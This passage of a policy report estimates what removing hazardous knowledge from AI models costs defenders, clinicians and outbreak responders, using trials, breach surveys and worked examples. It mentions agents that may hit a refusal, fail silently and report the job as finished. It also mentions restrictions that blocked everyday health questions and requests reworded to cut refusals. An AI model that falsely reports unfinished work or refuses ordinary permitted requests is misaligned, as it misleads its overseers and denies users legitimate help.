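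Evidence from computer security points the other way. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) asked 24 experts and 24 novices to work out how two unfamiliar programs operated, as a malware analyst does with a suspicious file. Each participant had AI help with only one of the programs. The researchers scored the participants' written explanations and divided each score by the time taken. AI roughly doubled the novices' rate, bringing it level with the experts', while the experts' rate showed no significant change. Some experts did worse because the model reported security flaws that didn't exist.

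For an expert at a task like this, g could be close to zero. But participants in Basque and colleagues' study used models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o, and current models are far more capable. The study was also too small to rule out a modest gain for experts.

These findings are easier to reconcile if a model's value depends on how much the professional already knows. Experts could work out Basque and colleagues' programs in a little over an hour without help, so a model had little to add. Virologists scored only about 22% on the troubleshooting test even in their own specialities, and the review reports that the best model scored 43.8%. The gap is likely to be largest on problems beyond a professional's own knowledge. A doctor at a small hospital who suspects a rare infection may be closer to a novice than to a virologist, and could lose much more than a specialist who already recognises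 it. An average for each profession would hide this difference.

### What substitutes recover

Whatever the size of g, users will try to get the help elsewhere, and a fallback model provides some without their having to look. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes by hand, 30 with the full model and 35 with the weaker model that answers in its place. The restriction then adds five minutes, not 30. An analyst can treat this as a gap of five minutes, or as a gap of 30 minutes with k equal to one-sixth, but applying both reductions would count the fallback's help twice.

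A good document can also take the place of a model. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the researchers gave every participant the scientific paper that described the method they needed. Participants with AI scored 53.4% and those without it scored 58.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. The result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. It still suggests that k may be low when the user knows which paper to read, but a clinician who hasn't yet identified the disease doesn't know that.

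Rewording a request is another substitute, but it works only for refusals. When Campbell and colleagues removed claims of authority from requests, refusals fell to about 63% of their previous number. If rewording were the only substitute and took no time, k would therefore be about 0.63 for those requests.

Some teams are well prepared to switch models. Banstola and colleagues ran their assistant on open-weight models that the security centre hosted on its own small computer, partly to keep sensitive data inside the organisation, and analysts could choose among three of them for each ticket. If a commercial provider had filtered its model, the centre would have lost nothing on these tickets. A team without such a system would first have to build one. Suppose building it takes four hours and recovers all the lost help. A team facing 40 affected questions, each with a half-hour gap, would lose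 20 hours if it didn't switch and four if it did, so k is 0.2. A team with three such questions would lose only an hour and a half without switching, so switching isn't worthwhile and k is 1.

The team may be least able to spare those four hours during an attack. Campbell and colleagues argue that defenders in an active incident don't even have time to reword a refused request. Hugging Face switched models in July 2026, but few organisations know AI models as well as it does. For most organisations, k during an attack depends on whether they set up an alternative beforehand.

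Autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one, may have no substitute when a model refuses a request. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can retry the request or do the work by hand, whereas an agent may fail silently and report the job as finished. If each step of a 20-step task had an independent 5% chance of refusal, an agent would meet at least one refusal 64% of the time. A developer can reduce the harm by programming the agent to try another model or alert a person, but must do so before the emergency.

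Some effects of substitution take years to appear. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) reports that people without expertise who had worked on security problems with AI kept some of their improvement when they went back to working alone. Someone who has already learned from a model would lose less when the knowledge is removed from it. A newcomer who never had the model's help would miss that training and do worse on later tasks, even those done without AI. The annual formula doesn't include this later loss.

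### An example with 1,000 security analysts

Suppose a developer removes knowledge of attack methods from a model that 1,000 security analysts use. Every input in the calculation below is an assumption, including that all 1,000 use the model, but published measurements suggest some of the values.

The low value for the number of AI-assisted tasks, 80 a year, is close to Singh and colleagues' rate of about seven requests a month. The middle value, 200, is roughly the yearly pace of the two heaviest users in Banstola and colleagues' study, who worked part-time. The high value, 1,000, means four or five tasks every working day. Refusals are a rough proxy for the share of those tasks that need the removed knowledge. The middle and high values for this share, 10% and 30%, are close to the refusal rates that Campbell and colleagues found for all requests and for malware analysis, respectively.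 The low value, 2%, describes a team that mostly checks routine alerts.

The low value for the time lost per task is five minutes, about 30% of a 15-minute ticket. The middle value is 20 minutes, about 30% of a job that takes a little over an hour, like the exercises that Basque and colleagues set. The high value of an hour is a guess, as are all three values of k. The low k suits a team with another capable model ready to use, and the high k suits a team with no alternative.

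| Input | Low | Middle | High | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts using the model (N) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Assumed |
| AI-assisted tasks per analyst per year | 80 | 200 | 1,000 | Assumed, with measurements behind the low and middle values |
| Share of those tasks that the removal affects | 2% | 10% | 30% | Assumed, with refusal rates as a proxy for the middle and high values |
| Affected tasks per analyst per year (q) | 1.6 | 20 | 300 | Calculated from the two rows above |
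| Time lost per affected task (g) | 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 60 minutes | Assumed, with measured task times behind the low and middle values |
| Share that substitutes do not recover (k) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Assumed |
| Hours lost per year (N × q × g × k) | About 13 | About 3,300 | 270,000 | Calculated |

Each analyst loses a little over three hours a year in the middle case and 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, in the high case. The high case would apply only to a team that spends most of its time on malware and has no alternative model. In the low case, the loss could be zero, since Basque and colleagues found that AI gave experts no significant gain.

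Most of this spread comes from q, the number of affected tasks. With the other inputs at their middle values, moving q from low to high raises the total from about 270 hours to 50,000. Doing the same with g raises it from about 830 to 10,000, and with k from about 670 to 6,000. The inputs are also unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. If the three ranges are independent and each covers the middle 90% of a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a scale where equal steps multiply the value by the same factor), the total has a 90% chance of falling between about 90 and 42,000 hours. About 70% of the variation on that scale comes from q.

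Counting affected tasks would therefore narrow the estimate more than another benchmark would, and may be easier. A security team that logs its AI requests could randomly sample a few hundred and have experienced analysts mark those that need knowledge the developer plans to remove. This would show whether q is nearer to two tasks a year or 300, though not how much time the analysts would lose on each request.

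The total is also a poor measure of the harm from delay. Suppose 1% of the 20,000 affected tasks in the middle case arise while an intruder is still in the network, and k is 0.9 for those tasks because the team has no time to switch. They account for 200 × 20 minutes × 0.9, or 60 hours, which is less than 2% of the total. An hour lost on a routine ticket takes up roughly an hour of an analyst's time. An hour lost during an intrusion needs a separate value of v because it may also give the attacker another hour to steal data or shut down a hospital's systems.

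## What does weaker defensive help cost in health?

An hour that a doctor loses because an AI model lacks some piece of knowledge is worth about as much as a security analyst's hour. Any larger loss falls on patients. A diagnosis may come late, an outbreak may spread longer before anyone responds, or a vaccine may arrive after many of the people who needed it have fallen ill. Researchers have estimated the harm from such delays, but nobody has measured how much delay removing hazardous knowledge causes, so each calculation below combines an estimate of harm with an assumed delay.

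### Late diagnosis

Suppose a doctor would recognise a disease at the first visit with an unrestricted model's help, but only four weeks later without it. The delay in treatment lowers the patient's chance of survival. The expected loss is that reduction multiplied by the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) the patient would have gained by surviving.

Some of the best evidence on how late treatment affects survival comes from cancer. In *Mortality due to cancer treatment delay*, Hanna, King and colleagues (2020) pooled 34 studies covering 1.27 million patients. They measured the harm as a hazard ratio, the death rate of patients who waited divided by that of patients who did not. For surgery on five types of cancer, the ratio was between 1.06 and 1.08 for each four weeks of delay. The researchers compounded the ratio for longer delays, so the 1.08 for breast surgery rises to about 1.17 at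 eight weeks and 1.26 at 12 weeks. They estimated that a 12-week delay in surgery for all breast cancer patients over one year would lead to about 6,100 more deaths in the United States and 1,400 more in the United Kingdom.

The same figures can be used to estimate the loss in QALYs. Hanna and colleagues assumed that 12% of breast cancer patients would die even without a delay. A ratio of 1.08 raises that to about 12.9%, or roughly 0.9 more deaths among 100 patients who wait four extra weeks. If we assume each death loses ten QALYs, the total is nine QALYs, or about 33 days of healthy life per delayed patient. To estimate the loss from removing knowledge, an analyst would also need to know how often a weaker model delays a diagnosis. If doctors consulted the model for 100,000 patients a year and one in 1,000 was diagnosed four weeks late as a result, there would be 100 such delays and a total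 loss of nine QALYs a year.

Hanna and colleagues measured the wait from diagnosis to treatment, or from one treatment to the next. A missed diagnosis causes a delay before either wait begins, so applying their ratios to it is an extrapolation. All 34 studies were observational. Patients who wait longer may already be frailer, which would make delay look more harmful than it is. But hospitals often treat the most urgent cases fastest, which would hide some of the harm.

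Newer evidence shows that the harm from delayed treatment varies with the disease. *Treatment delay significantly increases mortality in colorectal cancer* pooled 20 studies published up to 2025 and found a hazard ratio for death from any cause of 1.12 for a four-week delay and 1.39 for 12 weeks. The rise in deaths from the cancer itself was not statistically significant, as one would expect if frailty explained part of the effect. *No detectable impact of short-term treatment delays on lung cancer survival*, a similar analysis of 15 studies, found ratios of 1.00 at four weeks and 1.01 at 12. Applying the breast cancer figure to lung cancer would therefore count deaths that may not occur.

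A filter aimed at biological weapons would probably leave most knowledge of tumours in place. It is more likely to remove knowledge of illnesses caused by the organisms and toxins it covers, and some of these illnesses progress within hours. Botulinum toxin, a potential weapon, also causes botulism, a rare paralysis that people can get from badly preserved food. An antitoxin neutralises toxin still circulating in the blood but cannot reverse paralysis that has already set in. A doctor who has never seen a case, or a model that has never read about the toxin, may mistake botulism for a stroke, and the paralysis can spread while treatment is delayed.

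The arithmetic is similar for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Suppose, for illustration, that each hour without treatment raises the odds of death by 4%. A six-hour delay would then raise a 20% risk of death to about 24%. That is four more deaths per 100 patients, over four times as many as from a four-week delay in breast surgery. However, doctors who suspect sepsis usually start broad antibiotics before they know which organism is responsible, so a model that could not name the organism might cause no delay at all. Most of the loss would come from the few cases where the usual drugs do not work.

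### What AI help has added in clinics

Trials of AI help in clinics compare using a full model with using none, so they give only a rough upper limit on the loss from removing hazardous knowledge, at least for models as capable as those tested.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports a trial of AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. When a clinical officer finishes part of a patient's record, GPT-4o checks it and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Between January and April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians in 15 clinics, and the researchers compared 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors,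 who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits, which implies that the share of visits with such an error fell from about 35% to 29%. The improvement depended on how clinics used the tool. In the first month, clinicians often ignored red warnings, and the drop in both kinds of error was too small to distinguish from chance. Penda then coached them and showed them how they compared with their colleagues, and the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%.

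The benefit to patients is less clear. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. This difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Doctors who rated the same notes also agreed only modestly on whether a note contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and its staff helped run it, which is another reason to want an independent test.

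A later, larger trial at the same network, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured patient outcomes. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main measure, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were instead 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

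Expert reviewers rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate more often, but patients' results did not clearly improve, for several possible reasons. Nearly 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, so there was little room for improvement. Clinicians fully followed the tool's advice in only 19.5% of the 1,000 red warnings that experts reviewed, although the experts judged about 92% of the warnings definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The control group may also have already benefited from the tool. Penda had given its clinicians an earlier version in 2024, and the rollout that Korom and colleagues studied ended four days before the trial began. In that rollout, clinicians with the tool made fewer mistakes over time even before it warned them.

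A 14-day measure also misses benefits that take longer to appear. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinical officer credited the tool with prompting her to refer an infant with a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. An untreated heart defect might not count as a treatment failure within two weeks, though one case is little evidence of how often the tool prompts such referrals.

Neither study tested a model with hazardous knowledge removed, and no published clinical trial appears to have done so. Other evidence on patients is scarce. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls the 2026 trial one of the first randomised tests of whether generative AI improves results for patients.

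A rough bound is still possible. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, so five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients would mean 2,000 fewer a year. If removing hazardous knowledge cancelled the tool's entire benefit in 1% of visits, about 20 more treatments would fail each year. The 1% is an assumption, and the calculation spreads the benefit evenly across visits, though most of it probably comes from the difficult ones. A crude filter could affect a larger share of visits, because 60% of the patients in the trial had a fever or an infection.

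A broader restriction can affect many more visits. Anthropic reported that its August 2026 update cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing, mainly by letting through everyday health questions and more clinical requests. If the tests reflect ordinary use, the original restriction affected six or seven times as many biology requests as the revised one. Anthropic did not report how the earlier fallbacks affected patients' health.

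### Outbreaks

A late answer in an outbreak also harms people who were never patients of the laboratory that needed it. If cases double every T days, an outbreak with C cases today will have C × 2^(t/T) cases after t days. Starting the response d days late multiplies the number of cases at that point by

2^(d/T)

If cases double every seven days, a three-day delay in the response multiplies them by 2^(3/7), or about 1.35. If the response then works as well as it would have earlier, later cases increase by the same factor, because they come from a larger starting number. An outbreak that would have ended at 20,000 cases ends at about 26,900. If 2% of the infected die, about 138 more people die.

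The extra cases depend heavily on how fast the disease spreads:

| Delay in the response | Cases double every 3 days | Cases double every 7 days | Cases double every 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 26% more | 10% more | 4% more |
| 3 days | 100% more | 35% more | 11% more |
| 7 days | 404% more | 100% more | 27% more |

Substitutes matter as much in an outbreak as in a clinic. If cases double every seven days, identifying the virus two days late means 22% more cases, but only 5% more if a specialist laboratory cuts the delay to half a day. For a given average delay, uncertainty makes the expected loss larger. An even chance of no delay or a six-day delay averages three days, but multiplies cases by 1.41 on average, compared with 1.35 for a certain three-day delay, because three extra days add more cases than three fewer days prevent.

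The formula will overstate the harm in many real outbreaks. Many outbreaks die out early by chance, and in large ones growth slows as people become immune or avoid each other. More importantly, weaker help from the model may not delay the response. Hospitals can isolate patients with suspicious symptoms before anyone identifies the virus, and a laboratory may spend longer waiting for samples than interpreting them. The model would probably be most likely to save time in analyzing viral genomes, which people do entirely on a computer. Even there, anyone estimating the harm would have to show that weaker help delayed the response, not just the analysis.

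The absolute loss also depends on when the delay happens. A three-day delay when there are ten cases adds three or four cases at first, and contact tracers may still be able to find everyone. The same delay at 10,000 cases adds 3,500.

### Vaccines ready sooner

Saving even one day can be very valuable in a worldwide pandemic. In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, set a goal of having a vaccine available within 100 days of recognising a new threat, about a third of the time it took for COVID-19. Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024) estimated what meeting this goal would have achieved in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*.

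Researchers fitted a model of how COVID-19 spreads to excess deaths in 180 countries and territories, excluding China. They then reran it with vaccination starting on 20 April 2020, 100 days after scientists published the virus's full genome and 232 days before vaccination actually began. With the same restrictions and pace of vaccine rollout, 8.33 million fewer people would have died in the model by the end of 2021, or 57% of all excess deaths in that period.

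Dividing the deaths by the days gives an average of about 36,000 lives for each day saved, though the value of a particular day would depend on the state of the pandemic. Countries that had vaccinated few people when the Delta variant arrived had the most to gain from earlier doses. The average falls to about 25,000 in a version of the model where governments used the vaccine to reopen sooner, lifting restrictions after they reached vaccination targets. That version gave 5.76 million fewer deaths and an average of 70 fewer days of restrictions per country. CEPI funded the study, though the researchers report that they had full freedom in its design. They warn that earlier vaccination might have changed how people behaved and how the virus evolved.

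Only a small part of a 232-day gain could come from an AI model. Saving a day on one task brings a vaccine forward by a day only if that task is holding up everything else. For the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, scientists chose the design within days, while trials took most of the year. A model that ranks viral mutations badly might therefore not delay the vaccine at all. A skilled laboratory could also recover much of the lost help cheaply by retraining the model, as Maiwald and colleagues showed.

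Even so, a tiny chance of delay matters when a single day's delay could cause an estimated 36,000 deaths. If a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 has a 1-in-50 chance of starting in any year, and removal has a 1-in-100 chance of delaying the vaccine by one day, the expected loss is 36,000 × 1/50 × 1/100, or about seven deaths a year. Both probabilities are invented, and no published experiment narrows down the chance of delay.

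### From lives to money

The US Department of Health and Human Services uses a central VSL of $14.1 million in 2025 dollars (Kearsley, 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). In the United Kingdom, the Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, the *Green Book*, has valued a QALY at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices, and transport planners value a prevented road death at between £2 million and £3 million. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, for many years used a threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. The Treasury's figure reflects what people would pay for better health, while NICE uses its threshold to judge which treatments are worth their cost out of a limited budget.

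A four-week delay for 100 breast cancer patients leads to the loss of about 0.9 lives, or nine QALYs. That loss is worth about $12.7 million at the American VSL, £630,000 at the Treasury's value per QALY, and £180,000 to £270,000 at the NICE threshold.

Much of the difference comes from the choice between lives and years, since QALYs give more weight to people with more years ahead of them. An analyst can also turn a VSL into a yearly value by spreading it over the years a typical person has left. Spread over 40 years, with future years discounted at 2% a year, $14.1 million comes to about $515,000 a year. At that rate, which is illustrative and not official, the nine QALYs would be worth $4.6 million. Barnsley and colleagues found a similar effect when they valued the lives that earlier vaccination would have saved. The total was $22.6 trillion counted in lives and a lower $14.4 trillion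 counted in years of life, because COVID-19 mostly killed older people.

A developer weighing removal should therefore value health the same way for the people removal might harm and the people it might protect. If the developer counts attack victims in lives and patients whose care is delayed in QALYs, the difference in units could determine the result.

The country makes an even larger difference. Barnsley and colleagues gave each country its own VSL. Dividing the value of the lives saved by the number of deaths averted gives the average for each income group, and the last column applies that average to the 0.9 deaths in the breast cancer example:

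| Country income group | Deaths averted | Value of those lives | Value per death averted | Value of 0.9 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.33 million | $12.90 trillion | About $9.7 million | About $8.7 million |
| Upper-middle | 1.94 million | $5.48 trillion | About $2.8 million | About $2.5 million |
| Lower-middle | 4.80 million | $4.48 trillion | About $930,000 | About $840,000 |
| Low | 0.26 million | $0.019 trillion | About $73,000 | About $66,000 |

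High-income countries account for 16% of the deaths averted and 57% of their monetary value. Averting a death in a low-income country is valued at less than 1% as much as averting one in a high-income country. Applying the cancer figures to low-income countries is a simplification, because more patients there would probably die even without a delay.

The loss in health could easily be larger in a poor country even though its monetary value is smaller. Agweyu and colleagues note that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. A clinical officer in Nairobi who gets no help from a model is less likely than a clinician in a rich country to have a specialist to call, so k is probably higher in Nairobi. A valuation reported only in money could give the lowest rank to the clinic with the most patients at risk.

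A lower VSL is defensible when a government spends its own citizens' money on their safety. The amount they would choose to pay is a reasonable guide, and forcing them to pay an American price would leave less for food or schools. That reasoning fails when a company in one country decides what help patients elsewhere will get, because the patients do not choose the trade-off and do not get back the money they would have paid. Using a single value per QALY or DALY for everyone avoids this problem, as does showing the health loss in each country before converting it to money.

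### Objections to pricing health

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is a price on small changes in risk, not on the certain death of a particular person, as the US Environmental Protection Agency explains on its website. People put a price on small risks whenever they decide whether to pay for a safer car. Some people object that no sum of money can stand for a life, and this distinction doesn't remove their discomfort, but it does narrow the claim an analyst is making.

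Refusing to put a value on a health loss can also lead to it being counted as zero. In January 2026 the EPA announced that it would stop putting a monetary value on some of the health effects of ozone and fine particles because the estimates were too uncertain. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) points out that the agency had in effect valued those effects at zero while loosening air pollution rules. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* also criticised the decision. The same thing could happen with knowledge removal. If a developer puts a figure on misuse deaths but describes the clinical loss only as "some reduction in helpfulness", anyone adding up the figures will count the clinical loss as zero. Carrying both ends of a range such as the Penda trial's through to the total would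 avoid that.

Disabled people and their advocates object more specifically that QALYs undervalue extending disabled people's lives. Suppose a treatment gives two patients ten more years of life. One would live them in full health and gains ten QALYs, while the other has a disability that the scale weights at 0.6 and gains only six, although she may value her life just as highly. One answer is to count every added year as a full year, whatever the patient's health, and to use quality weights only for treatments that improve health without extending life. This avoids penalising people for a disability they already had, but it treats a year in a coma as equal to a year in good health. An analyst can calculate the loss both ways. The results will be close if a delayed outbreak response mostly kills people who were healthy before, and far apart if the missed diagnoses are among patients with serious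 chronic illness.

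## What does weaker defensive help cost in cyber security?

A security team that gets weaker help from its AI model loses working time, as a doctor does, but an intruder can use the security team's delay. The harm depends on how often an intruder is present and what the intruder can do in the extra time.

### From minutes to exposure

Security work often starts with an alert, an automatic warning that something on the network looks unusual. Most alerts are harmless. When one reflects a real breach, the time to identify the breach runs from its start until someone notices it, and the time to contain it runs from then until the intruder can do no more damage. Exposure is the broader period in which an attacker could act, including the days when a known flaw stays open before anyone has used it. The expected loss is the probability that an attacker acts during the exposure multiplied by the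 cost if one does.

A few extra minutes per alert can cause a long wait when a team is busy. Suppose one analyst receives five alerts an hour on average and needs ten minutes for each, with both the arrivals and the handling times varying at random. Under the simplest model in queueing theory, the average time from an alert's arrival to its resolution is

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of alerts the analyst can handle in an hour and λ is the number that arrive. With μ = 6 and λ = 5, W is one hour. If weaker help raises the handling time to 11 minutes, μ falls to about 5.45 and W rises to 2.2 hours, so one minute of extra work adds 72 minutes of delay. For an analyst who receives only two alerts an hour, the same minute adds less than two and a half. Real teams soften the effect by taking the most urgent-looking alerts first. The queue then mostly holds up alerts that look harmless,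 and an intrusion that looks harmless waits with them.

But hours in a queue cannot explain why breaches last so long. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), an article on IBM's annual survey of breached organisations, it took them an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it. A breach that lasts half a year has usually gone unrecognised, so failures to recognise an intrusion probably matter more than short delays. Suppose a team has a 10% chance each week of recognising an intruder, and so takes ten weeks on average. If a weaker model explains suspicious files less well and the chance falls to 8%, the average rises to 12.5 weeks.

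### Do longer breaches cost more?

IBM's survey is the usual source for how the cost of a breach changes with its length. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), produced with the research firm Ponemon Institute, puts the average cost at $4.99 million, 12% more than a year earlier. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, reports that the survey covered 602 breaches in 17 industries between March 2025 and February 2026. Breaches that lasted under 200 days cost $4.32 million on average, and longer ones cost $5.65 million. The previous year's figures, in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), were $3.87 million and $5.01 million.

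IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) puts the cost of a breach at $1,100 per hour. IBM doesn't show the calculation, but dividing $4.99 million by the 183 days to identification gives roughly that figure, while dividing by the full 247 days gives about $840. Valuing a delay requires the cost of one more hour, but both figures are averages over the whole breach. They include costs such as notifying customers, which an organisation might have to pay even if it found the intruder on the first day.

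The published averages put an upper limit on that cost. The overall average of $4.99 million is halfway between the averages for short and long breaches, so each group must contain about half the sample. Short breaches averaged less than 200 days and all breaches averaged 247, so long ones must have averaged more than 294, at least 94 days longer than short ones. The $1.33 million difference in cost is therefore at most about $14,000 a day, or $590 an hour. If short breaches averaged 150 days, it is only about $290 an hour.

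Even this ceiling assumes that a breach's length causes the whole difference in cost. SecureWorld attributes the gap almost entirely to how fast the organisations acted. Baker Donelson calls it a correlation, which is the safer reading, because IBM describes sorting the breaches by length but not matching them for size or type. In the 2025 survey, breaches of data spread across several kinds of storage lasted 276 days and cost $5.05 million, while those of data on the organisation's own premises lasted 217 days and cost $4.01 million. A complicated network can make a breach both slower to find and more expensive to clean up, and in that case finding it sooner would save only part of the extra cost. Breaches that the attackers announced were also longer and more expensive than those the organisation's own team found, but attackers who announce a breach are often demanding money, so these may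 be different kinds of incident.

IBM's comparison of organisations with and without AI has the same weakness. Those that used AI and automation extensively in security paid $1.93 million less per breach than those that used none, and their breaches were 65 days shorter, according to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). That is about $30,000 saved per day, more than twice the ceiling of $14,000, so speed alone cannot explain the saving. AI may also have limited the damage in other ways, or the organisations that bought it may have had better security to begin with. In the 2025 survey, breaches were 80 days shorter but the saving was about the same, at $1.9 million, which is also hard to explain if the saving depends on speed.

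In the 2025 edition, IBM also warned that its sample was not scientific, so margins of error do not apply, and that it probably contained too many organisations with mature security programmes. Interviewees marked their estimates on a number line instead of supplying accounting records, and the researchers left out very small and very large breaches. IBM sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in high estimates.

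In a controlled study, researchers decide who gets AI, so the results don't depend on who chooses to use it. In Basque and colleagues' study, AI help sped up novices but had no measurable effect on experts' speed. If experts do most of the work in a serious breach, that result gives little reason to expect AI to shorten it by 65 days. But the study covered one skill, and containing a breach also takes coordination, searches through logs and decisions about which systems to shut down.

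### Other records of losses

The typical loss in insurance claims is much lower. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) analysed 69,683 American cyber insurance claims for incidents between 2019 and October 2025. Among the claims with a recorded loss, the median was $83,000. One in ten exceeded $920,000, and only the top 2.5% exceeded $5 million. IBM's average breach would therefore rank among the most expensive few per cent of these claims.

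Verizon treats its figures as a minimum because they leave out uninsured losses and damage to reputation. The analysis drops claims on which the insurer neither paid nor expected to pay anything. Many of the claims concern small frauds that IBM would not count as data breaches. The median was about $38,000 for companies with revenue below $25 million and $283,000 for those above $250 million.

Losses in public records are much larger. The research firm Cyentia's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), sponsored by the US cybersecurity agency, used these records and found that the median loss had risen from $190,000 to almost $3 million in about 15 years. The latest figure is about 36 times Verizon's median. One likely reason is that small incidents often lead to insurance claims but rarely to public filings or lawsuits that reveal their cost. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts*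 (2019) gives an older estimate of $170,000 for a data breach, based on a set of more than 12,000 incidents. It puts the yearly chance of a data breach at an information company at about 1.5%, while Cyentia's figure for any significant incident in that sector is 8.4%.

Estimating an expected loss also requires an average rather than a median. Verizon chose not to publish its average but says it would be in seven figures, at least 12 times the median. A few large cases account for much of the total. Carrier Management (2025) reports that in a claims study by the firm NetDiligence, the average incident cost smaller companies $264,000 and large ones $10.3 million. Large companies accounted for 2% of those claims but 51% of the total cost, according to Mondaq's *NetDiligence Releases 2025 Cyber Claims Study Report* (2025).

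For attacks that hit many organisations at once, the largest events matter even more. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, estimated that each tenfold increase in the size of an event makes it five to seven times less likely. Events ten times larger therefore contribute 1.4 to 2 times as much to the expected loss. If this pattern continued without limit, the average loss would be infinite, so any estimate depends on where the analyst assumes the pattern stops. Henderson and colleagues expect an event 100 times larger than the biggest of 2020–2024 about once every 206 years, with losses of $100 billion to $250 billion. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the events observed, and they inferred the losses from numbers of victims. But if removing knowledge from a model made many defenders slightly slower during one such event, the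 resulting loss could exceed everything they lost on ordinary alerts.

Claims and public filings provide a check on the size of a loss. They cannot confirm IBM's link between cost and time, because they do not show how much less an incident would have cost if it had ended a day sooner.

### Flaws that are open to attack

A team can also lose help with finding flaws in its own software before anyone attacks. IBM found that half of the breached organisations used AI agents to hunt for or respond to threats, but only 18% used them to scan for and manage vulnerabilities. Removing knowledge of software flaws would therefore affect fewer teams today than removing knowledge of intrusions. That could change quickly, because models have become good at finding flaws. The security company Fortra (2026) quotes IBM's account of a leading model that found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities in April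 2026. In the tests by Saebo and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 78.1% of the safe tasks that it accepted and the researchers could check. All of these tasks involved finding and explaining a flaw, because the model refused the rest.

Finding a flaw protects users only once someone writes a fix and they install it, and neither figure covers those steps. Still, a small drop in the ability to find flaws could matter a great deal, because defenders need to find all the serious ones while an attacker may need only one. Suppose a system has 20 serious flaws and its owners have a 99% chance of finding each. They then have an 18% chance of missing at least one. If weaker help lowers the chance of finding each flaw to 97%, the chance of missing at least one rises to 46%. This calculation assumes that finding one flaw doesn't affect the chance of finding another, and an attacker would still have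 to find a missed flaw.

Once a flaw is public, attackers can start building an exploit while defenders are still working out whether it affects them. Saebo and colleagues gave two open-weight models descriptions of known flaws and the programs' source code, then tested how far they could get in building exploits. For 51 of the flaws, a proof of concept would bring an attacker close to a working attack. Without one, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash built working exploits for 29 of these flaws and MiMo V2.6 Pro for 32. With one, they succeeded on 43 and 44 respectively. The flaws were old and known to be exploitable, and the models may have seen some of the solutions in training, so they would probably succeed less often on new flaws.

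The researchers measured successes and computing effort but not time, and the evidence on time is mainly testimony. Saebo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that engineers with no security background obtained working exploits overnight with Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that the company released only to selected users. IBM writes that leading models cut attackers' timelines from weeks to hours, but gives no measurements. Even if both accounts exaggerate somewhat, a patch held for a monthly update may arrive long after the first exploit.

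An hour's delay costs far more for an exposed flaw than for a routine alert. Suppose, for illustration, that an exploit is circulating and an unpatched server has a 2% chance per day of a successful attack, which would cost $1 million. Each hour without the patch then costs about $830 in expected losses. For the routine alert, suppose that one in 1,000 is a real intrusion and that each hour of intrusion costs $590, the upper limit derived from IBM's figures. An hour's delay then costs 59 cents in expected losses. The delay also costs the analyst's wages in both cases, and these make up nearly all of the loss for the routine alert.

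The cost may also come in jumps, because many companies install patches only at set times. If the team needs an extra hour to understand a flaw but still makes this week's slot, the delay costs only wages. If it misses the slot, the server stays vulnerable for another seven days, with a 13% chance of attack and an expected loss of about $130,000.

### One team's yearly loss

In this example, a company with $100 million in yearly revenue and a security team of five uses an AI model that has lost knowledge of attack methods. The team loses working hours, takes longer to contain incidents, and suffers some incidents that better help would have prevented. The example estimates the lost hours using the earlier assumptions for 1,000 analysts and values them at a wage cost of $75 an hour.

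| Input or result | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted requests a year | 400 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Requests refused or answered badly | 8 | 100 | 1,500 |
| Hours lost after substitutes | 0.07 | 17 | 1,350 |
| **Cost of lost hours** | $5 | $1,250 | $101,000 |
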